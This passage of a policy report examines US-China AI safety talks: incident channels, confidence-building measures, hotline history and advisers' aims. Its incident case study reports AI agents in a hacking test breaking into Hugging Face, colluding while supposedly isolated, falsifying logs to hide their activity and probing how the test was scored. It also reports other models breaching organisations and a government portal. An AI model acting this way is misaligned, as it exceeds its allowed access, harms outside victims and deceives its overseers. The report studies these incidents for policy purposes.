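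Evaluators inside a company could find out whether it followed its own safety rules or those of its government. Several other American checks have the same purpose. The June 2026 order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days to test advanced models before release, and an Illinois law will require independent audits from January 2028. China's internet regulator requires security assessments from developers of large language models.

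Checks between states are harder because they must also work when a company and its government are hiding something together. Neither an auditor in Illinois nor a Chinese regulator would report their own country's secret programme to the rival government. But domestic checks are easier to accept, because a company reveals its secrets only to people its own government can punish for leaking them. Anthropic would face the full transparency-security trade-off if one of its evaluators worked for the Chinese government.

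Domestic checks could still help prepare for international ones. They would train evaluators and get companies used to keeping records that foreign inspectors could later verify. They might also partly meet Chinese state television's demand that Washington first show its rules bind American companies. But China would need to see the results, and the American test for deciding which frontier models need government review is currently classified.

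## What can talks achieve without verification?

Neither government has offered to let the other inspect its data centres, so for now the talks can only cover steps that work without inspection. The easiest are those a government would want to take whatever its rival did. For example, the United States gains from making its own models safer even if China does nothing in return. Such steps need very little trust, because a government loses little if its rival breaks its word.

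Diplomats call some of these steps confidence-building measures. They include hotlines, notifications and visits, which reduce misunderstanding without limiting what either side can build. Advice about the AI talks keeps returning to four measures:

| Measure | What a government gains even if its rival does nothing | Where the difficulty lies |
|---|---|---|
| Warning the rival of an accident | Less risk that the rival takes the accident for an attack | A warning can reveal secrets or failures |
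| Sharing test methods | Safer foreign models, whose failures could cross borders | Some tests also teach people how to build dangerous abilities |
| Keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists | Fewer attacks at home | Some companies give their models away |
| Improving safety at home | Fewer accidents at home | It can slow a country down in the race |

### Do both sides really gain by acting alone?

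Sharing test methods comes closest to a measure that both sides want anyway. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, suggests starting the talks with how to test models for extreme risks. It notes that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the lab's results similar to his company's. That is only one executive's impression, but it suggests the two countries' testers would have something to compare.

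A government still wouldn't want to share some things. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, warns that working out how to test for an ability can come close to working out how to build it. He would share a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary. This rule is sensible, but nobody can yet measure either percentage reliably. If the details seem too risky to share, he would have officials discuss general approaches to testing instead.

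The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to publish their latest research on alignment and control, the methods for making models do what people intend and for containing them if they don't. It thinks American publication could be useful even if China published nothing, because Chinese companies might build the methods into models that people around the world download.

Although both governments fear terrorists, keeping dangerous models out of terrorists' hands is difficult. China's models are almost all open-source, and users can modify them without the developer's knowledge (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). China gains influence by spreading its models, while an attack that used one could happen anywhere. A government that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore restrict such models less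 than the rest of the world would like.

In a Brookings Institution article, MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to press China about its open models. Beijing would see the pressure as an attempt to hold it back, and the United States encourages open models too. They suggest the two countries work together on making safeguards harder to remove, which nobody knows how to do well.

### What would the incident channel be for?

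*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts on the incident channel. Each text devotes one sentence to the channel, and neither defines an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investment fund founder Stephen Wu asked whether "incident" covered a stolen model, a break-in by AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

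Experts interviewed by VOA had different incidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) accessing websites or other online systems without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

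The threshold for sending a warning matters because companies deal with minor break-ins and software failures all the time. Officials would soon stop reading the warnings if every incident led to one, but waiting for a disaster would make the warning too late to prevent it.

Triolo thought the channel would need its own technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Sisson added that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The channel may therefore need engineers to handle most messages and a fast route to the leaders for the rest. So far, the only known contacts have been at a senior level. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent has met Vice Premier He Lifeng to create the dialogue.

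A government also can't report incidents it doesn't know about. Triolo said both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. Such rules would be useful even without the channel, since a government needs to know about dangerous accidents on its own territory.

According to The Straits Times, Bessent had described a direct alert channel as one purpose of the dialogue in Shenzhen. Afterwards he counted the understanding on military AI among the trip's major achievements, but the reports of his interview mention no progress on the channel.

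### Would the channel have carried a warning about Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA.

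The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Washington therefore could not have sent an accurate warning until a week after the attack ended, even if OpenAI had called officials at once and they had passed the message on the same day.

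Suppose the agents had attacked a Chinese website instead, and Beijing had used the channel on 14 July to ask whether the United States was responsible. American officials could have checked with their own agencies and truthfully denied ordering an attack. The honest answer about whether an American system was involved would have been that nobody knew yet. If they had said that none was, they would have been wrong and would have had to correct themselves six days later, and Chinese officials might well have taken the first answer for a lie.

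Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, sees no clear way for either government to assure the other that such an incident wasn't a deliberate attack. OpenAI's records could have helped provide that assurance after 20 July. METR concluded from its investigation that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, which is an unlikely aim for a state attack. But Beijing would have had to believe that the records were genuine and complete, even though these agents had falsified logs.

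Whether Washington would have warned Beijing about the actual attack depends on the threshold:

| Possible threshold | Would the attack have met it? |
|---|---|
| An agent breaks into online systems in either country | Yes |
| An accident or unexpected behaviour during AI research | Yes |
| A threat to national security | Unclear |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Probably not |

Washington would probably not have sent a warning, because the victim was an American company and OpenAI disclosed its role in July anyway. But China had reason to want one. According to VOA, Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, so foreign systems were also at risk.

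The incident could also be useful as teaching material. The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to open with a technical briefing on it, followed by questions from the Chinese side. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who called the attack "by far the most visceral evidence" of what losing control of AI could look like. China would not have to promise anything in return for the briefing, and its engineers could judge for themselves whether the account made technical sense.

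### How would anyone notice a false or missing warning?

A foreign victim can reveal that a warning was never given. In the United States, others may also expose what the federal government kept quiet. State attorneys general, for instance, have opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. China has fewer independent investigators, so the US government would be more likely than China's to be caught withholding a warning.

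Even then, a missing warning wouldn't prove bad faith. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If one of the three had been Chinese, Beijing would have had to decide whether Washington had hidden the breach for months or hadn't known about it.

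A state could also send a false warning, attacking its rival deliberately and then using the channel to call the attack an accident. The rival could test this claim by asking which accounts the agents used, how they got in, and what they copied. It could compare the answers with its own records and then shut the agents out. A real attacker would be reluctant to help with that, so a detailed warning is more credible than a bare apology. But the attacker could still reveal one route that the rival had already found and keep a second one secret.

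Sharing details also has a drawback for an honest sender, because the details show what its models can do and how well it monitors them. Triolo told VOA that how long the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

### Why did earlier hotlines go unanswered?

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks. US Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "invaluable in major crises" in 1983. In 1972 the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required their warships to keep a safe distance and not simulate attacks on each other. Officers from the two navies met regularly to go over complaints. The agreement needed no inspectors because a captain could see whether the other ship was breaking the rules.

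The United States and China agreed on a telephone link between their presidents in 1998, and they later added a line between their defence ministries, the Defense Telephone Link. These lines have often failed in a crisis, as Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* and Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing in ChinaTalk, both describe:

| Year | Crisis | What happened |
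|---|---|---|
| 1999 | NATO bombs the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Calls on the hotline go unanswered |
| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan | Calls on the hotline go unanswered |
| 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | China leaves the defence line unused and suspends talks on military, police and climate matters |
| 2023 | A Chinese balloon crosses the United States | The Chinese military does not connect a call from the American defence secretary |

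Sources disagree about whether China suspended the defence phone line after Pelosi's visit. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post, says that Beijing did and that the two countries agreed to unfreeze it in November 2023. Logogram says that China never formally suspended it. The difference is small in practice, because the line is of no use if nobody answers it.

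In each crisis the equipment seems to have worked, but Beijing was angry or embarrassed and chose not to talk. It might do the same after an American AI accident on Chinese networks, when Washington would most want to explain itself. A call could also come too late, because the defence line requires 48 hours' notice. A call requested at the start of the Hugging Face attack would have gone through when the attack was nearly over.

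Unlike a telephone call, however, a written warning can work without a reply. If Washington sent Chinese engineers a list of the accounts that its runaway agents were using, the engineers could block those accounts even if no Chinese official would answer the phone. A channel for written messages between technical offices would therefore be harder to disable by refusing to respond than a line between ministers.

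Regular meetings have also survived better than emergency calls. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose standing talks on AI incidents modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' militaries discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. They find that such talks last when they are regular, narrow in subject and useful to both sides.

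Officers from the two sides met again for maritime talks in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, days after Washington tightened its chip rules. They reviewed how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times (2026). A separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Global Times calls that the group's fourth meeting and UA.News calls it the first, perhaps meaning the first since the September summit. The Pentagon said the group had discussed additional channels for managing a crisis but gave no details of any agreement.

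### What should the talks aim for?

American advisers largely agree on the first steps. Even the R Street Institute, which opposes any signed limit on AI, supports channels for managing a crisis. They disagree about what should come next, and so about what would count as success:

| Adviser | What would count as success | Position by 21 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sheehan | Both countries get better at building AI safely and learn what the other is doing | Too early to judge |
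| Center for American Progress | An emergency line, a definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on slowing AI, open safety research and a joint presidential statement | A channel and further talks promised, the rest missing |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Technical experts exchange methods regularly, without bargaining | Bessent expects an exchange, but no timetable announced |
| Kimmel | At first, leaders back talks on catastrophic risks, then officials compare incidents and lessons | Leaders back talks on "risks and benefits" |
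| R Street Institute | Shared concerns and crisis channels, with no limits on AI | Met, unless the "joint guardrails" turn into limits |

Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the dangers of AI for its own security, whatever the other did, and would treat a binding agreement as a bonus. MacCarthy and Schonander adopt the same idea and cite the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons as a model. In their account, neither leader gave anything up in exchange for the other's promise, and the two governments negotiated only when and where to announce the pledge.

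The Center for American Progress also relies on self-interest, but it wants the talks to cover slowing AI development. It thinks Beijing has reason to listen, because a runaway AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. It thinks the Party probably worries most about an American laboratory releasing a model too early. This is plausible, but that worry would only make Beijing want American companies to slow down. China would need a further reason to slow its own companies.

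Kimmel polled 13 experts to test how realistic such hopes are. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six had taken part in unofficial talks on AI safety or worked in the field. They rated 12 possible topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly everything.

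Interviews with thirteen people drawn from one diplomat's contacts and their referrals can't settle the matter. The former officials have seen many talks with China fail, which may make them better judges of feasibility, or too pessimistic about a new subject. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics included chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and the danger from non-state actors. He suggests starting with these topics in a small working group that first shares information and later cooperates more closely.

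Several advisers also worry about who attends. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the disappointing Geneva meeting of 2024 partly on a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats. R Street complains that the Trump administration has repeated the mistake, this time on the American side, by putting the Treasury in charge. R Street fears that finance officials, who are used to negotiating commitments, will agree to binding promises because these look like results.

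R Street's wider worry is that friendly talks can drift into treaties that bind only the honest side. Its own examples give this little support, since the governments that met in Washington in 1921 came intending to limit their navies. The first official talks on AI led to no treaty and were followed by two years of silence. A more serious problem is that Sheehan, Kimmel, and MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep chip export controls out of the AI talks, although China wants to discuss those controls most. Sheehan would walk away if Chinese officials came only to bargain over chips.

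### Do such talks build the trust that verification needs?

MacCarthy and Schonander think the two governments might eventually discuss red lines, but only after gradual confidence-building has restored "a minimum level of trust". The early steps are easy, though, because each side wants to take them anyway. A state that planned to cheat on a later agreement would also want to avoid an accidental war and keep bioweapons from terrorists, so its cooperation on these steps is very weak evidence that it would keep that agreement.

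Suppose one government thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is honest. If 95% of honest governments and 90% of cheats would attend a routine meeting, attendance raises that estimate to about 51%. Attendance at ten meetings would raise it to about 63% if each counted as independent evidence, but this probably overstates the effect, since a cheat who attends the first meeting will probably attend them all.

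If the other government reports a dangerous accident in one of its laboratories that its rival would never have discovered, the rival has more reason to trust it. If 60% of honest governments and 15% of cheats would report such an accident, the rival's estimate that the government is honest should rise from 50% to 80%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an embarrassing admission that nobody forced could build a lot of trust through the incident channel, while a warning about damage the victim has already seen adds little. A cheat might still confess to a minor problem to hide a serious one.

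Sheehan has a more modest aim. He wants Americans to find out how well Chinese officials understand the dangers, not to trust Chinese intentions. He thinks conversation often makes it obvious whether someone has thought seriously about a risk. He is probably right, because it is hard to bluff through detailed questions about how to test a model. But a government that understands the dangers very well may still decide to race to develop AI.

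There is only weak historical evidence that talks build trust over time. The first limits on long-range missiles came nine years after the Moscow hotline, and they relied on satellites for verification. The American and Chinese armed forces have held maritime talks since 1998, yet China still refuses to negotiate limits on its nuclear weapons. Kimmel thinks China wants to catch up first and may take the same approach to AI.

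Talks can still produce things that inspectors would need later, such as a shared definition of an incident, tests that both sides accept, and a duty for companies to report accidents. None of these depends on trust, so the two governments could start work on them now.
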